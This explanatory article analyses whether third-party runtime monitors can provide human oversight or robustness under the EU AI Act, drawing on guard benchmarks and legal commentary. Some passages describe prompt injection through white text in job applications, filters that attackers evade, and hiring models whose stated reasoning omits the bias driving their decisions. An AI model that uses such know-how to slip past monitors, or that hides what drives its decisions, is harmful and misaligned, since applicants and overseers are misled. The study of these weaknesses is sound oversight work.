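# Can third-party runtime monitors count as human oversight under the EU AI Act?

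## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, the last of them in August 2028. The Act bans a few uses of AI and places few obligations on most others. Its heaviest obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. A high-risk system must, among other things, allow people to oversee it while it runs and be accurate, robust and secure.

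A runtime monitor is software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs, and blocks, alters, flags or logs them. Companies also sell such software as "guardrails". An organisation with duties under the Act might buy a monitor from an outside vendor, hoping it will meet some of those duties. Whether it can do so depends first on the Act's structure.

### A product-safety law

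Recital 9, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, ties the Act to the New Legislative Framework, the common scheme behind EU safety laws for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that scheme, the legislator sets requirements for a product, the manufacturer shows before sale that the product meets them, and public authorities check products already on the market.

The requirements apply to the high-risk system itself. Article 14, on human oversight, begins with the words "High-risk AI systems shall be designed and developed in such a way". Article 16 obliges the provider to ensure that the system meets the requirements, and Article 26 sets out what the deployer must do when using it. Only a high-risk system can comply with Article 14 or breach it, so a monitor on its own can do neither. The monitor's qualities count only to the extent that it becomes part of that system, or part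 of the measures that the provider lays down for using the system.

### Which systems are high-risk

*Article 6*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, sets out two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk.

An AI system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The law firm Cooley gives employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure as examples. A tool that ranks job applicants falls under employment decisions. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating them by automated processing of their personal data. A tool that ranks applicants usually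 does this.

An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require an independent body to assess the product before sale. For example, an infusion pump is a medical device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein, and it might have an AI function that stops the flow when sensor readings point to a dangerous dose. That function is high-risk because it is a safety component, meant to prevent harm to health, and the pump needs an independent assessment.

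A safety function in a machine, such as a system that halts a press when a hand comes too close, is no longer the textbook example of a high-risk system. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Articles 9 to 15 do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, describes the change in the same way. Some summaries are out of date on this point. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), for example, still lists machinery with medical devices and toys among the products that must comply with the Act by that date.

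Medical devices remain subject to the Act's requirements, though perhaps not all of them. The amended Article 2 allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where the sector's law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Until then, the maker of the pump cannot be certain that Article 14 will apply as written.

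The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which were open for comment until 23 July 2026, suggest that a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by putting a person in charge of it. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. The Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk. The same reasoning seems to apply to a monitor, since adding one to an employer's ranking tool does not change what the tool is for.

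### Provider, deployer, and a vendor without a title

Under Article 3, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not for payment. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A software firm that sells a tool for ranking job applications is its provider, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer. A company that builds such a tool for its own recruiters is both.

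Most of the obligations fall on the provider. It must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, run a quality management system, keep documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and correct any non-conformity found. The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

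The Act uses the term "operator" for the parties it regulates, which are providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives (who act in the EU on a provider's behalf). Selling a monitor for somebody else's high-risk system does not by itself put a company on this list. The closest description of such a company is in Article 25(4), which covers third parties that supply "tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk system. The supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

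Articles 14 and 15 do not mention runtime monitors by any name. Legislators were aware of such products by 2026, though. Recital 12 of the Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters among the safeguards that can keep an image generator from producing sexual images of people without their consent. In that recital they count as technical measures under one of the Act's prohibitions, and it has no bearing on who oversees a high-risk system.

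### The seven requirements

Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act contains the requirements for high-risk systems. Leaving out Article 8, which obliges systems to comply with the rest in the light of their purpose and the state of the art, there are seven:

- Article 9 requires a risk management system, which the provider runs throughout the life of the AI system in order to find risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and bring them down to an acceptable level.
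- Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data with which developers train, validate and test the system.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation, complete before the system goes on sale, from which an authority can judge whether the system complies.
- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, in logs, over its lifetime.
- Article 13 requires instructions for use that inform the deployer of the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and oversight measures.
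- Article 14 requires a design that lets natural persons oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which the system must keep up throughout its lifecycle.

Article 9 also requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Mitigation and control measures are for risks it cannot eliminate. The provider must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A third-party monitor would usually be a control measure, so a provider could hardly use it to justify leaving a known, fixable fault in the system.

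Human oversight (Article 14) and robustness (Article 15) are separate requirements, and a system may meet one and fail the other. Suppose job applicants can raise their ranking in an AI recruitment tool by hiding instructions to the AI in white text on a white page. That weakness falls under Article 15, and it remains even if a recruiter has the means and authority to overrule the tool. If the provider fixes the weakness but gives the recruiter no way to disregard a ranking, the tool has a problem under Article 14.

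### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. A substantial modification, roughly an unplanned later change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, requires a new assessment.

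In many cases, providers assess their own systems. The current rules are in Article 43, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. For every area of Annex III except biometrics, the provider follows an internal control procedure that involves no outside body. A provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards (European standards with a special legal status) or, where available, common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. Products under Annex I, such as the infusion pump, go through the procedure in their own sector's law, with the AI Act's requirements added.

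The provider of the ranking tool is therefore the first to decide whether a monitor helps to satisfy Article 14 or Article 15, and it records its reasons in its technical documentation. An authority may not see that reasoning until it asks for proof of conformity or something goes wrong. The Commission can also bring the other areas of Annex III under outside assessment.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement after a system is sold. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising providers whose system runs on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, developed by the same company or group. There are exceptions, including products under Annex I. For example, the AI Office would supervise a model developer that sold a ranking tool built on its own model, but a national authority would supervise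 a firm that built the same tool on an unrelated company's model.

*Article 99* caps fines for breaches of the provider's duties under Article 16 and the deployer's under Article 26 at €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €4 billion could face a fine of €120 million. Articles 14 and 15 are not on the list of provisions that attract these fines, but Article 16 obliges the provider to make the system comply with them, so a provider that fails to do so can still be fined. For small and medium-sized enterprises, and since the Omnibus also for slightly larger "small mid-caps", the cap is the lower of the two figures.

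The maximum fine rises to €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 99*) and falls to €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority misleading information (Eduverse, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a digest of the text in force since 27 July 2026). A provider that exaggerated to an authority what its monitor can do would also risk the lower fine.

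The Omnibus added the obligations of "providers and operators" under Article 25(2) and (4) to the list of obligations that carry fines of up to €15 million. Article 25(4) covers written agreements with suppliers. A monitor vendor that is neither a provider nor another kind of operator seems not to be covered by that wording, even though it shares the duty to make the agreement.

### When the duties apply

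The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Parliament and Council agreed on the final text in June 2026. The Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, six days before the first original date.

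The recitals give two main reasons for the delay: the standards meant to help providers show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those providers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

A provider that lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Rebuilding an old system around a monitor after that date could end this exemption. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

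The delay did not change the substance of the two duties. The Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component, the rules on classification, suppliers, conformity assessment and fines, and some details on data and documentation. It did not amend Articles 9, 12, 13, 14, 15 or 26, and the European Commission's *Article 14*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, has the same wording as in 2024. Under a new paragraph in Article 42, however, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The Commission also has to publish guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which may settle points that the text leaves open.

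### The question

Suppose a software firm provides a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer deploys it. A third company supplies a monitor that checks each ranking while the tool runs, blocks some and passes others to a recruiter. The remaining questions are whether that monitor can supply the human oversight that Article 14 requires, or the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that Article 15 requires, and which of the three companies is responsible when it falls short.

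## What runtime monitors do and how well they detect problems

In the recruitment example, the ranking tool takes in an application and produces a score. A runtime monitor checks the data at one or more points in that process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's description of where its toolkit NeMo Guardrails can run these checks.

### One application, step by step

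If the tool runs on a large language model, the monitor first checks the job application. It can reject the text, which stops further processing, or alter it, for example by masking a date of birth. If the tool fetches other documents for the model to use, such as notes on the vacancy, the monitor can check those too and drop or edit them.

The model then produces a score and perhaps a few sentences explaining it. The monitor checks this output before the recruiter receives it, and can again reject or alter it. If the tool also acts on the result, for example by emailing a rejection, the monitor can check that action too. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) treats checks on actions as a separate layer that complements text filtering, because they sit between the model and the company's other systems rather than between the model and its user.

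After each check, the monitor may pass the case on, block it, rewrite it, escalate it to a person or log it, and it may do more than one of these at once. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a monitor that specialises in escalation. For each action an AI agent proposes, the monitor chooses between carrying it out, asking a person and refusing. On an email service that was not in its training data, it chose correctly in 85% of cases.

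### How a monitor reaches a verdict

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules. One of NVIDIA's filters searches prompts for words on a blocklist. A policy engine checks more complex conditions, which a developer writes in a small formal language. According to Maxim AI's *Best AI Guardrails Platforms in 2026*, conditions in the company's Bifrost product can refer to a message's length, its keywords or the model it is going to. An employer could write a rule that no rejection goes out without a recruiter's name attached. These rules are fast, they give the same answer every time, and an auditor can read them, but they catch only problems that somebody anticipated.

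A trained classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. It then scores each new text, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. Meta's Llama Guard models are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and testers use the probability of "unsafe" as the score. A classifier can handle wording that rule writers did not anticipate, but its errors are harder to predict than a rule's, and its developer chooses the categories of harm.

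In other products, a second language model judges each case against a written policy and returns a verdict, often with reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. The customer can change the policy by editing its text, without retraining the model. Generating the reasons takes time, though, and the verdict may come without a usable confidence score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that reasons before its verdict with one that outputs only a label. The label-only guard's confidence scores closely tracked its accuracy, while 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one.

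Statistical detectors compare a case, or a batch of cases, with earlier ones. A drift detector warns when recent inputs or outputs differ from those of a reference period by more than a set amount. An anomaly detector warns when a single case is far from earlier ones, such as an infusion pump sensor reading well outside the usual range.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, apply statistical monitoring to fairness. Their tool reads a stream of decisions and can check, among other things, a condition known as demographic parity:

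|P(A = 1 | G = 1) − P(A = 1 | G = 0)| ≤ ε

Here A = 1 means a favourable decision, such as a place on the shortlist, G indicates whether the person belongs to a protected group, and ε is the largest gap that the user will accept. The tool updates both probabilities as decisions arrive and issues a warning once the gap exceeds ε. The researchers also used it to compare languages in the Google Play Store's content-moderation decisions for December 2025. The store handled over 90% of the Italian and English content automatically throughout the month, but the German share often fell below 80%, a difference that can be seen only across many decisions.

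### What happens after a finding

For the legal question, the method of detection matters less than what the product does with a finding. Four types need separate names:

- A silent blocker stops or rewrites the case without telling anyone. An application that it blocks never reaches the recruiter.
- An alerting monitor tells a person, who then decides. It may hold the case until the person has answered, or let it through with a warning.
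- A recorder logs the finding for later review and leaves the case alone.
- A stop control lets a person halt the system, whether or not the monitor has found anything.

One product can belong to several types, depending on how the customer sets it up. FairMon is an alerting monitor. NVIDIA's checks reject or alter content, so they act as silent blockers unless the customer adds an alert.

### Where the monitor sits

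A monitor inside the provider's system can have the widest access. It can check retrieved documents, intermediate results and proposed actions. If the provider runs the model on its own machines, the monitor can also use the model's internal computations, as the detectors in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) do. It usually cannot detect what happens after the ranking leaves the tool, such as whether a recruiter opens the applications at the bottom of the list.

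A deployer can put a monitor in a gateway, a server that passes calls from the deployer's software to AI models. To use the Bifrost gateway, a customer changes the address to which its software sends calls. Bifrost can then check inputs and outputs separately. Maxim AI reports that Bifrost adds only 11 microseconds per request, but a check that calls a guard model will take much longer. A gateway also handles only the traffic that passes through it. If the employer uses the ranking tool through a website, the calls between the tool and its model run on the provider's servers, so the employer's gateway receives at most the job application sent to the tool and the ranking it returns.

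The vendor can also run the monitor in its own cloud. The monitor then receives only what the customer sends, which may be a single text without the job description or the other applicants' rankings. Applicants' personal data also leave the customer's systems. The vendor can improve the monitor without any work by the customer, but the error rates the customer measured earlier may no longer apply.

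Fairness monitors need less access to the model than other kinds of monitor. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes one that checks an opaque system as it runs and reports results with statistical error bounds. An employer could in principle run such a monitor on a ranking tool even if the provider keeps the tool's workings secret.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and threshold

The detection rate, which researchers usually call recall, is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A monitor that flagged everything would detect 100% of harmful cases but be useless, so neither rate means much without the other.

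Both depend on the threshold, the score at which the monitor starts to flag. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases and also flags more harmless ones. Raising it does the reverse. Suppose that a monitor checks 10,000 rankings, of which 100 are faulty. With invented but plausible rates, three settings of the same monitor might give these results:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty rankings missed | Sound rankings flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
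|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 5 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| High | 50% | 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |

Even at the high setting, two flags in three are wrong, because sound rankings outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1. If the monitor alerts a person, someone has to read every flagged case; otherwise, the system treats every flagged applicant differently.

A threshold set on test data may produce more false alarms in real use. *Beyond AUROC* set thresholds at which detectors flagged 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts, then applied them to messages from real users. One detector's false-alarm rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the model it was protecting. In the example above, a rate of 27% would mean about 2,700 false alarms where the buyer expected 495. Calibrating on the same number of real messages lowered the rate, so the cause was the kind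 of data, not the amount. A provider or deployer therefore has reason to set the threshold using its own traffic.

That is only possible if the monitor returns usable scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that its reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its detection rate when only 1% false alarms were allowed. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) found that three guards tended to score borderline texts, which annotators had labelled "sensitive", as clearly safe or clearly harmful, seldom as something in between. A company that planned to escalate only uncertain cases to a person would get few of them from these guards.

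### What tests have found

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven guards in 13 language settings. It drew its rules from AI laws and policy documents, including the AI Act for Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The harmful items were plain requests, less obvious requests in professional language, and answers from a model. The table gives results for six of the guards. The false-alarm rates are for plain requests, and the delay is the average per item on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

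| Guard | Detection, plain requests | Detection, less obvious requests | Detection, model answers | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 44% | 27% | 13.3 s |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 24% | 22% | 0.8 s |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 4% | 3% | 6% | 0.3 s |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 30% | 16% | 3% | 4% | 0.3 s |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 46% | 47% | 45% | 46% | 0.05 s |
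| OpenAI's moderation service | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | not measured |

The smallest Llama Guard flagged harmful and harmless requests equally often, so its flags did not help tell them apart. The best performer, gpt-oss-safeguard, was also by far the slowest. A recruiter might not mind waiting 13 seconds for one ranking, but 10,000 applications would take a single processor about 37 hours.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each item, while most of the others had to rely on their built-in categories of harm, which may not include breaches of an AI law. Some of the labels are also disputable. People who checked a sample agreed with 82% of them overall and with 73% of those on model answers. Zhao and colleagues also built their own guard, which performed best after training on the same kind of data. With full training, it detected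 99% of plain requests. When they left a tenth of the rules out of its training, it detected only 65% of the plain requests that broke those rules, or 77% if they supplied the text of the rule.

Guards' detection rates also vary widely by subject. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on texts about eight fields, including human resources, where the rules came from large companies' policies on matters such as misconduct and discriminatory hiring. Virtue AI, one of the institutions behind the study, sells guardrails, but none of its products were tested. On the two sets of human-resources texts, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety detected at most 3% of the harmful items, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail detected 43% and 40%, and IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) detected 89% and 87%. However, Granite Guardian's overall scores imply that it also flagged roughly a third of the harmless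 texts. On items based on the AI Act, Azure detected 1%, Bedrock 27% and Granite Guardian 79%.

Microsoft and Amazon may have changed their products since then. IBM reports that Granite Guardian models also took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

Specialist language seems to be part of the difficulty. *ExpGuard* (2026) attributes the weakness of general guards in finance, healthcare and law to a lack of specialist knowledge. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested guards on 1,100 risky medical questions. The guards prevented some unsafe answers, but their blocking was brittle and seldom came with safe advice, which a patient in an emergency may need.

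Most guards do worse outside English. Tasawong and colleagues had native speakers prepare or check texts in seven Southeast Asian languages, then compared how guards performed on these texts and on English versions. Their measure summarises performance over all thresholds, with 100 as a perfect score. On general safety topics, Azure's product scored 80 in English and 75 in the other languages, Google's Model Armor 79 and 73, OpenAI's product 88 and 78, and Lakera's 82 and 73.

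These figures do not carry over directly to the EU's languages, because developers have far more training data for most of them. Zhao and colleagues trained their guard in English, German and Dutch, and it did about as well in the other two languages as in English. Neither study covers Finnish or Greek, so a buyer in Finland or Greece would still need results in those languages.

The same guard's false-alarm rate can also differ between tests. *Exstill* (2026), a vendor's own comparison in six languages, found that gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 18% and 29% of harmless content. In *BabelSafe*, the same two Qwen3Guard models flagged 5% and 12% of the harmless plain requests. An advertised false-alarm rate is therefore of little use unless the vendor also says which texts it tested the guard on.

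Determined attackers get past such filters, and Kang and colleagues found that even the best guards in their test were vulnerable.

### Unsafe text and unfair decisions

Vendors have built most of these products to catch unsafe text, leaks of personal or confidential data, and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads). *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) notes that guardrails mainly check a model's inputs and outputs and do not address business approvals, regulatory compliance or auditability. Some of these checks are relevant to high-risk systems. For example, a prompt injection filter could catch an applicant who hides instructions in white text.

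The Act is also concerned with harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an unfair rejection doesn't look like unsafe text. For example, a job applicant's score of 41 out of 100 contains no insult and leaks no data. Monitors can miss even openly harmful answers. In tests by Tasawong and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 (8B) misjudged over 99% of the cases that paired a harmless prompt with a harmful answer. The human-resources items in *Poly-Guard* are texts about misconduct, not decisions on applicants. Zhao and colleagues say their own test measures whether a text conflicts with a rule, not whether an organisation meets its legal obligations.

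Reading the model's reasons does not solve the problem, because they may leave out what drove the decision, and a judge that reads only those reasons would then miss it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that factors including race and gender influenced models' hiring decisions without appearing in their stated reasoning. One model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages.

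The effects can also be too small to show in any one case. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models as résumé screeners. The oldest favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, while some newer ones favoured Black applicants by up to 3.0 points. Only a statistical monitor could detect gaps this small. If a tool shortlists about a tenth of applicants, the monitor would need data on about 800 applicants from each group to distinguish a three-point gap from chance. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that a monitor distinguished fair from unfair hiring systems after a fairly small number of decisions, but the systems were simulated and the unfair ones were designed to be unfair. A small employer might never receive enough applications, but a provider could pool results from all its customers if they agreed to share them.

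Such a monitor also needs data on which group each applicant belongs to, which many employers do not collect. Demographic parity does not account for qualifications, so a gap in selection rates may have an innocent explanation, and equal rates may hide unfair decisions. FairMon can check a stricter condition, equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups. This check requires data on which decisions were right, but employers rarely find out how rejected applicants would have performed in the job.

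## What Article 14 means by human oversight, and whether software can supply it

Article 14 concerns what people can do about an AI system's faults, however well a monitor detects them. No court has interpreted the article's five short paragraphs, and the Commission has not yet published its guidelines on them.

### The five paragraphs and Recital 73

Article 14(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, assigns oversight to natural persons, meaning human beings rather than legal persons such as companies. Therefore, neither a monitor nor the company that sells it can be the overseer, although the company's employees might be. The system's design must include suitable "human-machine interface tools". For the ranking tool, these could be a screen that shows the recruiter each score with the reasons for it, and a control for changing the ranking.

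Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without opening their applications. Oversight is meant especially for risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements" in the same section of the Act, such as risk management and robustness.

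Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must either build measures into it, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. A monitor that an employer later adds on its own initiative therefore does not fit either type.

Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

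- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what the system tells them;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
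- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A system's safe state is not always "off". For example, a patient may depend on the drug that an infusion pump delivers, so stopping the pump could do harm.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, for example by cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so software cannot be one of the two verifiers. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14(5) is the only part of Article 14 that expressly requires a person to approve every decision.

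The preamble comes closer to describing a monitor. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and responds to the human operator, and that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. ("Human operator" here seems to mean the person running the system, not the Act's collective term for the parties it regulates.) The recital also calls for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers' decisions about whether, when and how to intervene.

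A policy engine that prevents the ranking tool from emailing a rejection without a recruiter's name would be an operational constraint of this kind if the tool cannot switch it off. A language model that checks the tool's output is a weaker candidate, because instructions hidden in that output might change the result of the check. The recital lists such constraints alongside a responsive system and competent people, not as a substitute for them. Recitals only help to interpret the articles and cannot relax the duties in them.

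### The argument that a monitor is enough

A vendor could argue that a provider satisfies Article 14 by building in a good runtime monitor, because Article 14(3) lets providers ensure oversight through measures built into the system, and a monitor is such a measure. The vendor could add that the overseer needs the five abilities only so far as they are appropriate and proportionate, and that very little human ability is proportionate if the monitor reliably catches problems.

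Article 14(3) does allow a provider to rely on built-in measures alone. But those measures have to ensure oversight, and Article 14(1) makes oversight something that natural persons do. A dashboard or a stop button helps them do it, unlike a filter that works without anyone's knowledge.

A monitor that a provider builds into a tool is an oversight measure only if it helps somebody oversee the tool. A filter built in as a risk control under Article 9, or as protection against attacks under Article 15, does not necessarily do that.

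The words "as appropriate and proportionate" give the vendor the most latitude. *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle), by Krzysztof Wojdyło of the law firm Wardyński & Partners, takes "proportionate" to refer to how intensive the oversight is and "appropriate" to how well it suits the type of system. On this reading, a low-risk system might need only periodic checks, while a highly autonomous one with serious effects might need constant monitoring. If users can easily undo a system's effects, the provider might not have to offer the option of not using it. But Wojdyło warns providers against using the word "appropriate" to drop any of the listed measures. In Wojdyło's view, the minimum is actual human oversight and the ability to halt the system and to prevent or reverse its undesirable effects.

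The grammar of Article 14(4) supports that limit. The phrase qualifies what the overseers must be able to do, so it presupposes that overseers exist. Article 14(1), which requires oversight by natural persons, has no such qualification.

Even if all the vendor's premises were true, its conclusion would follow only if a measure for ensuring oversight could replace the overseer. Nothing in Article 14 supports that assumption.

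The vendor has a better argument from the law's purpose. If the law aims to reduce harm, and a monitor prevents more harm than a tired recruiter, requiring the recruiter seems to defeat that aim. Wojdyło reports that critics of AI regulation also doubt that people can properly oversee a machine that exceeds their intellectual abilities. But Article 14 prescribes the means, human oversight, as well as the aim. Its background is the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, written by an expert group that the Commission set up. The guidelines treat respect for human autonomy as a principle in its own right, and Recital 27 repeats the group's view that humans should be able to control and oversee AI systems. The critics may be right that requiring human oversight was a poor choice, but providers still have to comply.

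### A layer beyond the technical measures

Article 14(4) requires a provider to supply the system in a way that enables natural persons to do the five things on the list. A monitor therefore counts towards meeting this requirement to the extent that it enables people to do them. Wojdyło accepts that machines may support the overseer, for instance by providing information about what the system is doing, but says they may not replace the overseer's own awareness of it. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, similarly says in its guide to human oversight that people may hand over some control to an AI system for efficiency, but never all of it, partly because somebody has to answer for what the system does.

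Article 14(2) provides a second argument, from the structure of the Act. Suppose the provider of the ranking tool installs a monitor with the middle setting from the earlier example, which catches 80 of 100 faulty rankings. The other 20 are risks that persist despite the technical measures, which are exactly the risks oversight should address. The monitor can't address them because it has already scored them as sound. If the provider could also count the monitor as its human oversight, nobody would be left to look for those 20.

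The words "in particular" in Article 14(2) weaken this argument. They mean that oversight also deals with risks other than these, so the paragraph does not forbid a provider from using one product for both purposes.

A vendor's product might block hidden instructions in job applications, which falls under Article 15, and also show the recruiter unusual rankings with an explanation, which falls under Article 14. Nothing in the Act assigns each product to a single article. AESIA treats features that providers build for transparency under Article 13 as also helping the overseer understand the system and interpret its output. *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025) reports contributor Tristan Radtke's finding that the effectiveness of oversight depends in practice on effective tools in particular.

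The reply is sound, but the provider has to justify each function separately. Evidence that the product blocks 95% of attacks doesn't show whether a recruiter can understand a ranking or reverse it. The two functions may also fail together if they share one detector, because a faulty ranking that the detector misses is neither blocked nor shown to the recruiter. The overseer then needs a way to find faults without relying on the monitor, such as applicants' complaints or checks on rankings that the monitor passed.

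The table sets out what a monitor could contribute to each of the five abilities in the recruitment example.

| The overseer must be able to | A monitor can | A monitor cannot |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system and monitor its operation | Warn of drift and anomalies; show error rates over time | Understand the tool's limits for the recruiter, or take over the judgement of whether an anomaly matters |
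| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Display known errors; record how often the recruiter accepts the tool's ranking | Be alert in the recruiter's place; its own "no fault found" may cause over-reliance |
| (c) Interpret the output | Show reasons, confidence scores and what would have changed the result | Decide for the recruiter what the score means for this applicant and this vacancy |
| (d) Not use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Hold a rejection until the recruiter decides; carry out and log the decision | Exercise the recruiter's discretion |
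| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Provide a stop control; pause the tool and alert the recruiter | Replace the recruiter's power to stop the tool when the monitor has found nothing |

Detection and blocking, the main functions of most products on the market, help mainly with (a) and (e). The abilities under (b) and (c) depend more on training and screen design. For automation bias, AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether users notice. In one example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the correct dose. The provider supplies the function, and the deployer uses it before release and in training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. A monitor that inserted fake rankings into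 a real recruitment round would go against this advice.

### Present in the process, or only able to override?

None of this settles how closely the person must be involved. If a recruiter has to approve every ranking, a monitor can only help with that task. If the recruiter only needs to be able to overrule the tool, a monitor may also select which rankings the recruiter looks at.

AESIA takes the stricter view. Its guide came out of the Spanish pilot of a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and authorities try out the rules together. The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the Omnibus. It calls for "human presence at some point in the process" and distinguishes three levels of involvement:

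- With a human in command, a person has ultimate responsibility for the system and makes the critical decisions. AESIA wants this in every case.
- With a human in the loop, a person intervenes in every action before it takes effect. AESIA usually recommends this for high-risk uses, even when the number of actions is large.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action afterwards. AESIA does "not particularly" recommend this for high-risk uses, because the harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo.

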